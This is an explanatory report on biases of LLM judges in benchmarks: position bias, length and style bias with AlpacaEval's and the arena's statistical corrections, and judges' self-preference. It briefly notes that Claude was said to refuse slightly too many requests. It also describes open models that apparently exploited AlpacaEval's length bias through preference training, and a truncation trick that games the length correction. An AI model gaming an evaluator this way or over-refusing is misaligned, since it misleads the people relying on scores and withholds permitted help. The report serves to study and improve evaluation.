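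| Procedure | Open model's result |
|---|---|
| Open model always first | 76 wins |
| Open model always second | 16 wins |
| Random order | 46 wins on average, usually between 38 and 54 |
| Both orders, reversals counted as ties | 16 wins, 24 losses and 60 ties |

Random order removes the bias on average, but each of the 60 undecided questions is still a coin toss, so the open model would win in about one run in eight. A longer test reduces this noise. With the same judge and AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, the win rate would be uncertain by just under three points either way, instead of nearly eight.

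Judging each question in both orders removes the chance involved in picking one at random. If a tie counts as half a win, the open model scores 46%, the same as the average for random order. People would give it 40%. The judge's score is closer to 50% because the 60 undecided questions count as an even split, whatever people think of those answers. A developer could truthfully announce that the open model was "equal or better" on 76% of the questions, although most of those ties mean only that the judge couldn't decide.

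*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that, in real data, inconsistent verdicts weakened the judges' measured preference for particular families of models. For 55.4% of pairs, its four open-weight judges picked a different winner when the order of the answers was swapped. The measured preference was about three times as large when only the consistent pairs were counted.

Leaving out the reversals would give the right answer in the worked example, 16 wins out of 40, but only because the judge's firm verdicts split the same way as people's votes. It would also leave fewer than half the questions. But reversed verdicts may be no better than guesses. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges compared pairs of answers from JudgeBench, where one answer is known to be correct. Their original verdicts were right on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping the answers didn't change the verdict, and on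 47–51% of the pairs where it did.

A statistical model can undo some of the pull towards a draw. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, treat position as a fixed push on the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers answer A to answer B:

log-odds with A first = 2θ + 2β

log-odds with A second = 2θ − 2β

Here θ is the judge's preference for A itself and β is its position bias. Adding the two lines cancels β, and subtracting them cancels θ. With only one order, we can't separate θ from β, however many questions the judge answers. Suppose a judge prefers A 95% of the time when A comes first and 20% when it comes second. The simple average is 57.5%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 69%. The 69% estimate assumes that the position bias is equally strong in both orders.

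### Making the judge itself more consistent

Another approach is to include worked examples in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave the judges three sample judgements, one for each possible verdict, and GPT-4's consistency on the near-identical answers rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. Its remaining errors favoured the first and second answers almost equally. GPT-3.5 improved less, and its bias moved from the first answer to the second. The longer prompts cost four times as much, and GPT-4's agreement with human experts stayed about the same, so Zheng and colleagues kept the prompt without examples.

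Wang and colleagues tried averaging several judgements. Three of the researchers labelled each of the 80 comparisons between Vicuna and ChatGPT as a win, tie or loss, and the team used the majority label as the answer key.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost for 80 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, marks before explanation | 52.7% | $2.00 |
| GPT-4, explanation before marks | 56.5% | $2.00 |
| Average of six GPT-4 judgements in one order | 60.9% | $6.38 |
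| Average of three GPT-4 judgements in each order | 62.5% | $6.38 |
| The same, with people deciding 20% of the questions | 73.8% | $23.10 |
| One person, on average | 71.7% | $30.00 |

Asking for the explanation first adds no cost. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so an explanation that follows the marks can't influence them. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the explanation and the repeated judgements. Using both orders instead of one added only 1.6 points, or about one question in 80, for the same money. Swapping the order is still necessary to keep one model from gaining an advantage across the whole test.

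The 73.8% may be inflated. People decided the 16 questions on which GPT-4's six judgements disagreed most, and their majority verdict was apparently also the answer key, so those answers would have been correct by definition. The human costs assume pay of $7.50 an hour.

Developers can also train a judge to ignore position. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-13B on 20,000 arena votes, which raised its consistency from about 15% to 65.0%, matching GPT-4's. The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes newer training methods that reward a judge for giving the same verdict in both orders.

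Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained a judge on answer pairs whose order, length and formatting they had varied without changing the meaning. The full training raised the judge's agreement with human labels on one test from 69.6% to 76.8%. Agreement still reached 75.7% without the stage aimed at these superficial features, so that stage added only 1.1 points, though it may have improved consistency more.

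### Position bias in current judges

The best judges now change far fewer verdicts than GPT-4 did in 2023, but small models can still be as inconsistent as Claude-v1 was. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could declare a tie. These are some of the averages:

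| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | First place won both times | Second place won both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.9% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 22.1% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.1% | 45.7% | 3.5% |

For the top three, most of the changed verdicts involved a tie in one order and a winner in the other. The verdict switched from one model to the other in only 3% to 7% of comparisons. If ties count as half a win, always placing a model second instead of first would raise its win rate by about seven points with GPT-5 as the judge and lower it by about one point with Gemini. Seven points can decide a comparison between closely matched models, so swapping the order is still necessary even with a strong judge.

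These averages may make the judges look slightly less sensitive to order than they are. Human annotators declared a tie in 94.6% of the safety comparisons, and a judge that declares ties as often has little opportunity to favour either position. Across all twelve judges, position bias was strongest on relevance.

Consistency figures from different studies are hard to compare because they depend so much on which pairs of answers are judged. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that a version of the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B gave inconsistent verdicts on 44.4% of pairs, compared with 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-4B was inconsistent on only 16.6% of a different set of pairs.

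When Jayarao and colleagues ran the same model with its reasoning mode on, the proportion of verdicts that changed with the order fell by roughly half, to 8.7%. Consistency improved most on reasoning questions, from 76.4% to 96.4%. On difficult chat questions it rose from 72.8% to 80.0%, so one verdict in five still depended on the order. Reasoning took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation, which is comparable to judging both orders.

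Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested newer judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* by swapping the order of the answers in 439 pairs. To separate the effect of position from chance, they also sent each original prompt twice unchanged, and subtracted how often the verdict changed on repetition from how often it changed after the swap. Swapping the answers hardly changed the verdicts of the 2026 judges, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, one answer in each pair was already labelled as better, so this was probably an easier test than comparing two models of nearly equal strength.

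Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The order of the answers affected the verdicts of all eight. However, these models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges, so judging every pair in both orders would still be far cheaper than judging it once with a leading LLM.

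## How much does a longer answer gain, and can the score be corrected?

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a judge's tendency to prefer a longer answer even when it is no better. It can easily distort comparisons between open and proprietary models, because a model fine-tuned on a proprietary model's answers learns their length and layout much faster than it learns facts. In one test, the same model's AlpacaEval win rate was 22.9% when a single sentence asked for brevity and 64.3% when it asked for detail. AlpacaEval and the arena now offer statistical corrections for length. These have changed the rankings, mostly in favor of proprietary models on AlpacaEval, but they can't separate padding from useful detail.

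### Padding and extra detail

Zheng and colleagues tested whether three LLM judges preferred padded answers. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer above the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). The judges always declared a tie between identical answers, so the failures weren't just arbitrary choices between equal answers.

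GPT-4's result comes from only 23 answers, so its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. The test also used repetition, which is the easiest kind of padding to spot. A longer answer usually adds something new, such as another example or a caveat, and the judge has to decide whether the addition is useful.

Dubois and colleagues tested this more ordinary kind of length on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They ran each model with its usual prompt, then with the instruction "Answer with as much detail as possible", and then with an instruction to be as concise as possible without leaving out anything necessary. These are some of the win rates before any correction:

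| Model | Asked to be concise | Usual prompt | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (open-weight) | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |

The gap between 22.9% and 64.3% equals about 313 points on the arena's scale, nearly twice GPT-4's lead over Vicuna-13B in June 2023. Some of that gap may be deserved, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. But the model had the same knowledge under all three prompts, and a buyer who saw only the two extreme scores would think they came from very different models.

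Mixtral scored higher when asked for detail than GPT-4 Turbo did when asked for brevity. Few developers would publish such a lopsided comparison, but a developer can train a model to write at length, which has much the same effect and leaves no visible instruction in the prompt.

### Do people prefer longer answers too?

If people like longer answers as much as the judge does, the judge is predicting their preferences correctly and there is less to correct. AlpacaEval's developers originally took this view. They shuffled the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because people had shown similar biases in the data they analysed. According to Dubois and colleagues, they reconsidered after the benchmark became a public leaderboard and they found that models could exploit the judge's bias in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

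Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows how human votes varied with answer length. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, runs a chat application that offers many models. The application occasionally shows a user a second, anonymous answer next to the one from the model in use, and the user picks the better one or declares both good or both bad. The answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

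People therefore tend to choose the longer answer, but these figures don't measure the effect of length alone. The models that write the most may also be better, and a difference of 2,000 tokens, or well over a thousand words, is far larger than the difference between two typical replies. When Scale AI adjusted its ranking for length, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Scale AI concluded that part of their appeal came from a bias towards longer responses.

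Extra length deserves a vote only when it makes an answer more useful. Suppose someone asks why a program crashes. Adding two sentences about the cause to the corrected line would help the person avoid the same mistake. A page of general advice about testing would add far more words but very little help. A statistical correction based only on word count can't account for this difference in usefulness.

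### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two outcomes will occur, to the judge's verdicts. The log-odds that the judge prefers the model's answer to a particular instruction are

log-odds = θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ.

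The model term, θ, is the model's general strength relative to the baseline.

In the length term, d is the difference in length between the model's answer and the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The length coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge prefers length in this model's answers. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so each additional paragraph counts for less than the one before.

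The instruction term accounts for how the baseline may be much better at some tasks, such as coding, than at others. γ is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly the tested model's chances of winning depend on that difficulty.

After fitting the coefficients, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, as if the two answers in each pair were equally long. They then use the other two terms to calculate the model's chance of winning on each of the 805 instructions. The average of these chances is the length-controlled win rate.

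Suppose a model has θ = −0.4 and φ = 0.8, its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is left out. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.8 × 0.76 ≈ 0.61, so the log-odds are −0.4 + 0.61 = 0.21, or a win rate of 55%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4, or a win rate of 40%. The model appears slightly ahead of the baseline, but in the regression, its entire lead comes from the length term.

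The same model would have these win rates with answers of other lengths:

| Length compared with the baseline's answers | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation shorter | 27% |
| The same | 40% |
| Half a standard deviation longer | 49% |
| One standard deviation longer | 55% |
| Two standard deviations longer | 59% |
| Three standard deviations longer | 60% |

The corrected score still behaves like a win rate, so if one model scores 40% against another, the other scores 60% against it. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, lose this property. The fitted coefficients also predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, including pairs the judge never compared.

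For a leaderboard of 120 models, the regression has 1,165 coefficients (three for each model and one for each instruction), fitted to 96,600 verdicts. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the instructions once, from all the models, and then fit each model's three coefficients separately, so a published score stays the same when someone adds a new model.

### Which models moved

The correction raised most proprietary models on the March 2024 leaderboard and lowered several prominent open ones. In this table, length is the average length of a model's answers compared with those of the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo.

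| Model | Length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 32% shorter | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 44% shorter | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat (open-weight) | 24% shorter | 26.5% | 36.6% | up 5 |
| Snorkel-Mistral (open-weight) | 28% longer | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral (open-weight) | 23% longer | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |

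Snorkel-Mistral is a small open model fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. For this entry it wrote 16 answers to each instruction, and a separate ranking model chose the one to submit. It was six points ahead of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, on the raw win rate, but ten points behind once the win rate was corrected for length. If the two models' odds against the baseline combine as arena ratings do, the correction lowers Snorkel-Mistral's expected win rate against Claude from 57% to 39%.

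The correction also reversed a comparison in the Mixture-of-Agents tests, where the open model WizardLM 8x22B had a higher raw win rate than GPT-4o but a lower corrected one.

The biggest falls in rank were among open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people or their stand-ins prefer. Dubois and colleagues considered this consistent with open models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. The exploitation need not have been deliberate, because training on preferences that favour long answers will make a model wordier even if its developer didn't intend it.

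The correction doesn't penalise open models as such. Qwen, which wrote shorter answers than the baseline, gained ten points, about as much as Claude. Guanaco-13B dropped 12 places even though its win rate fell only from 3.5% to 3.0%, presumably because terser models near the bottom overtook it. One terse model, Falcon-7B-Instruct, rose from 2.1% to 4.0%.

The corrected score was much less sensitive to requests for brevity or detail, at least for the baseline model. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, or 68 points on the arena's scale, down from 313. Mixtral's three scores were all between 23.0% and 23.7%. But Claude 2.1's still ranged from 18.2% to 30.3%, or about 116 arena points, more than half the 201-point range of its raw scores. A developer could therefore still raise Claude's score considerably by asking it for detail.

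Dubois and colleagues also compared the ranking with Chatbot Arena's, using 38 models that appeared on both leaderboards. The correction raised the Spearman rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. This implies that a typical model's positions on the two lists differed by a little under four places before the correction and a little over two after it. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07 for the improvement. This is suggestive but above the usual threshold of 0.05.

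### What the correction can get wrong

The estimate is least reliable for the wordiest models. If a model always writes more than the baseline, there are no verdicts on answers of equal length, so the regression has to extrapolate. This isn't necessary for a model that sometimes writes less than the baseline and sometimes more, because its verdicts show directly how it does at equal length.

Suppose the model in the worked example always writes answers between one and three standard deviations longer than the baseline's. Its win rate then varies only from 55% to 60%. A regression with θ = 0.3 and no length effect predicts 57% for every instruction, which is off by at most about three points. With 805 verdicts, chance could easily hide a difference that small, so the data barely show whether the model wins because its answers are longer or because they are better. But the length-controlled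 win rate is 40% with the worked example's coefficients and 57% with the regression that has no length effect.

A link between length and winning doesn't prove bias, even with plenty of short and long answers. The regression's length term also captures the effect of whatever goes along with length, including worked steps and useful examples, so setting it to zero removes their benefit too. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its corrected win rate was still eight points below its usual 50%. The score alone doesn't show whether the short answers were worse or the correction was too weak.

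Dubois and colleagues call it a simplifying assumption that users want to compare answers of equal length. Someone choosing a model to answer customers' questions on a phone screen wants short answers, so a model that needs twice as many words shouldn't be scored as if its answers were half as long. Someone who wants study notes may prefer longer answers.

A developer could also try to exploit the correction by cutting bad answers short. The losses then coincide with very short answers, so the regression attributes them to length and removes their effect from the score. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, truncating its answers to a few characters unless they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%.

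To limit this problem, they added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient small unless the verdicts strongly support a larger one. This lowered the truncated answers' score to 12.2%, still more than three times their raw score, and hardly changed the scores of ordinary models. But it also lets the always-wordy model above keep most of its advantage, because that model's verdicts fit two explanations almost equally well and the penalty favours the one with little or no length effect.

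Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two alternatives. A length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline and one for instructions where it wrote less. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the two models' average answer lengths.

| Method | Correlation with the arena | Variation between concise, usual and detailed prompts | Points gained by truncating answers |
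|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced version is easy to abuse because a model may have very few answers on one side of the divide, and those few count for half the score. The length-normalised version resists truncation best, and benchmark designers who expected cheating might reasonably choose it. Dubois and colleagues preferred their own method because it matches the arena more closely and still produces a win rate.

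The higher correlation with the arena is weaker evidence for the length correction than it seems. Dubois and colleagues call the arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its visitors may attend to surface features more than to accuracy. In early 2024 the arena had no correction for length, and its voters turned out to reward length too, so a judge with no length bias would disagree with the arena about some models. The higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had rewarded length more than the voters did and that the correction brought the two closer, but it can't show that the correction removed the right amount of length bias.

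Judges may also reward superficial features other than length. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and more concrete measures of how well developers had trained models to behave. Researchers have also shown that answers with no real content can score highly on automatic benchmarks. MT-Bench, the source of the parity claims for Zephyr and Starling, has no built-in adjustment for length. Zheng and colleagues proposed remedies for position bias and for errors in marking maths, but not for padding.

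### Style control in the arena

In the summer of 2024, many followers of the arena were puzzled that GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their users expected. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a post in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, examined battles between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It attributed the result to GPT-4o-mini's distinctive style of lists and line breaks, and to Claude refusing slightly too many requests.

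LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the arena's style control. Besides length, it adjusts for three formatting features: headings, bold text and lists, which chat models produce with a simple notation called Markdown. LMSYS added four terms to the Bradley-Terry model that it was already fitting to the votes:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

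Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature: length in tokens, number of headings, number of bold passages or number of lists. Each γ is the weight voters gave to that feature. The regression estimates the strengths and the weights together, and the strengths become the style-controlled arena scores.

For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their total, then puts the features on a common scale. If one answer has 520 tokens and the other 500, the result is 20/1,020, or about 2%. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it is 20/60, or about 33%. AlpacaEval's correction uses the raw difference in length, so it would treat these two cases alike. LMSYS's version seems closer to what a reader would notice.

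LMSYS fitted the regression with length alone, formatting alone and both:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, the first row means that an extra standard deviation of length multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28. The wordier of two equally strong models would then win 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a 43-point lead on the arena's scale. An extra standard deviation of all three kinds of formatting would raise the win rate only to 52%.

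The three formatting weights add up to 0.211 when the regression omits length, but only 0.074 when it includes length. Long answers tend to have more lists and headings, so without length in the regression, the formatting weights include some of its effect. The length weight in the first row could be inflated in the same way if voters respond to some other quality that long answers tend to have and the regression omits it.

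These are the ranks of some of the models before and after the adjustment (several models can share a rank):

| Model | Original rank | Controlled for length | Controlled for formatting | Controlled for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
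| Mistral Large 2 (open-weight) | 16 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Athene-70B (open-weight) | 16 | 16 | 17 | 17 |

The adjustment supported the complaints about GPT-4o-mini and Claude. GPT-4o-mini dropped more places when the ranking controlled for formatting than when it controlled for length, which fits its reputation for using lists. On hard prompts, which LMSYS ranks separately, it fell from fourth to 11th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

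LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but in its table Llama stayed sixth on all prompts after the correction and moved from fourth to third on hard prompts. The open models hardly moved as a group, and two small proprietary models, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini, fell the most. On AlpacaEval a few months earlier, the same kind of correction had mostly lowered open models. Wordiness evidently depends on how a developer trains a model, whether or not the weights are public.

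Style control estimates a single length weight from all the battles, so unlike AlpacaEval's method, it can use other models' battles to adjust the score of a model that is always wordy. But it assumes that voters reward length equally in every model, so a model whose extra words are mostly useful loses as many points as one whose extra words are padding.

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational, meaning that it didn't vary the length of answers itself. In its example, a model answers a reasoning question by writing out its steps, which makes the answer longer and may also make it more likely to be right. The regression could then attribute voters' preference for correct answers to length. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. A trial could, for example, show voters a plain and a formatted version of the same answer to separate the effect of layout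 from that of content.

### What counts as style?

LMSYS wrote that choosing which features to control for is partly a matter of interpretation. For example, it suggested that words associated with refusing could be another style feature. Controlling for them would raise Claude's score, but a user whom Claude refused to help had a sound reason to vote for the other model.

Scale AI instead controlled for the time an answer took to load. Its users tended to prefer slower answers, possibly because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from second place to seventh. If the extra reasoning improved the answers, the adjustment may also have removed some of that improvement from the score. Scale AI found that reasoning did help on harder prompts, but these were too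 rare in its data to affect the overall ranking much.

Formatting can also depend on how a leaderboard obtains the answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently use Markdown when Scale AI called them through the API, and Scale AI showed users the raw output. Controlling for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. This correction probably made the ranking fairer, because a business building a product on o3 can ask for the formatting it wants.

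In 2025 the arena extended the idea with *sentiment control*, which also accounts for the number of emoji in an answer and the answer's tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a model to insult them for fun.

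With the additional controls, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Arena warned that this analysis is observational too, so it can't rule out that cheerful answers might also be better ones.

### Style control since 2025

Voters' preference for style doesn't seem to have weakened as models have changed. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, found that the weights on the style features had stayed fairly stable. Developers could therefore still expect to gain votes by making a model's answers longer and more heavily formatted, and without style control those votes would raise the model's score.

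Style control is still in use. Arena's *FAQ* explains that one reason for using the Bradley-Terry model is that it easily accommodates additional features, such as style control. Arena also publishes the style-controlled text scores as a dataset on Hugging Face. In 2026, andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that the dataset lacked Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was in the top ten on Arena's website. Arena then updated the dataset by hand.

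Arena doesn't adjust for style by default on every leaderboard. In August 2025 it returned its leaderboard for web-search models to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. A style weight estimated on one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another, even within the same arena.

Arena has since used the same technique to correct for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. It found that voters in those battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression behind its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, so that the extra votes from these biases no longer count towards a model's strength.

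## Do judges favour their own answers and those of models trained on them?

Self-preference, which some papers call self-enhancement bias, is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality justifies. GPT-4 can prefer its own answer without being biased, because that answer may be better than the other model's. A judge may also favour models trained on its answers, because they write similarly.

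Judges' bias towards models trained on their outputs matters most for open replications. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's conversations, Zephyr on GPT-3.5-turbo's conversations and GPT-4's ratings, and Starling on GPT-4's rankings. GPT-4 then judged all three. The effect can be large. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that a small model won 55% of its comparisons when its own teacher was the judge and 37% when its opponent's teacher was. The evidence that judges favour their own answers is weaker than it first seemed.

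### The first measurements

Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that LLM judges and people gave six models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data, and that the differences were too small, to tell whether judges favour their own answers. They thought a controlled test would be difficult because it would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

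Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same AlpacaEval answers. These are the length-controlled win rates that each judge gave four models against GPT-4 Turbo:

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4, June 2023 version | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

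Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, nearly 13 percentage points more than GPT-4 Turbo gave it, but it also raised every other model's win rate. On the arena's scale, the change of judge raised Mistral Large by 94 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo by 92, so most of the rise may come from Mistral Large rating the baseline's answers lower. Claude 3 Opus shows a clearer sign of self-preference, because it gave itself a win rate three percentage points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did and gave the other three models lower win rates than GPT-4 Turbo did.

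All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and both Claude and Mistral Large preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to their own. Dubois and colleagues concluded that self-preference exists but is often smaller than the differences between models. This is less reassuring when two models are claimed to be nearly equal. Mistral Large's gap to Claude shrank from 7.7 points to 2.0 when Mistral Large was the judge.

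### Recognition or familiarity?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model compared its own summaries with the others, once to pick the better one and once to pick its own. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. The other two did better than chance overall, although Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from the human ones.

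Without human ratings of the summaries, the researchers couldn't measure how much of the preference was deserved, but they had indirect evidence that some of it was not. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed on whose summaries were better, their average probabilities of preferring their own would add up to 1 (0.7 and 0.3, for example). For every pair of models, the sum was greater than 1, so on some articles each model preferred its own summary, and they can't both have been right.

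After fine-tuning on pairs from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time, and their preference for those summaries rose as their recognition improved. Panickssery and colleagues consider this evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes the preference. In another test, they labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then favoured the summary falsely labelled as theirs, but there was no clear effect on the other.

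A judge could also favour its own answers without recognising them. Text that resembles a language model's own output is predictable to that model, and *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mentions a preference for such familiar styles as one possible mechanism, along with side effects of training on preferences. The distinction matters for open replications because familiarity would help any model that has learned to write like the judge, whereas recognition should help only the judge's own answers.

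### Deserved and undeserved preference

Chen and colleagues studied when judges are right to choose their own answers, using questions with checkable answers in maths, general knowledge (MMLU) and programming. Eleven open-weight judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. When exactly one answer in a pair was correct, a strong judge that chose its own answer was usually right. In maths, 96.6% of such choices by the largest Qwen 2.5 model (72 billion parameters) were correct.

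That figure is high partly because a strong model seldom gets the answer wrong when its opponent gets it right. If a judge's own answer is the correct one in 96 of 100 pairs, it can choose itself every time and be right 96% of the time, while missing all four of its mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore looked separately at the pairs where the judge answered wrongly and its opponent correctly. Qwen chose its own answer in 86% of these pairs in maths and 73% on MMLU. On both tests, judges that answered more questions correctly tended to choose their own answer in a larger share of these pairs.

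Even this doesn't prove self-preference. A judge that has made an error in a calculation may well accept the same error from anyone else. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, kept the better answer as the opponent, and defined self-preference as

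probability of choosing its own inferior answer − probability of choosing the other model's inferior answer.

A judge that merely guesses would choose its own wrong answer half the time, which looks bad in isolation, but it would choose the substitute half the time too. Its self-preference is therefore zero. Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, including those by Chen and colleagues and Panickssery and colleagues. These are some of the results:

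| Judge and test | Chose its own inferior answer | Chose another model's inferior answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Qwen's 54.1% in maths is lower than the 86% that Chen and colleagues reported, perhaps because Roytburg and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities instead of counting whole verdicts. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in the original studies remained after the control, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On the news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose an inferior summary when it had written it than when another model had. Another LLM, GPT-5, decided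 which summaries were inferior.

The bias disappears for many small judges, but about 20 points remain for some of the largest, although the maths result for Qwen 2.5 72B comes from only 20 questions. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so the study doesn't measure how much the leading judges of late 2026 favour themselves.

The control may also hide a preference for familiar writing. If the substitute comes from a model that writes like the judge, familiarity raises both probabilities and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. A judge can therefore show no self-preference on this test and still favour models that imitate it.

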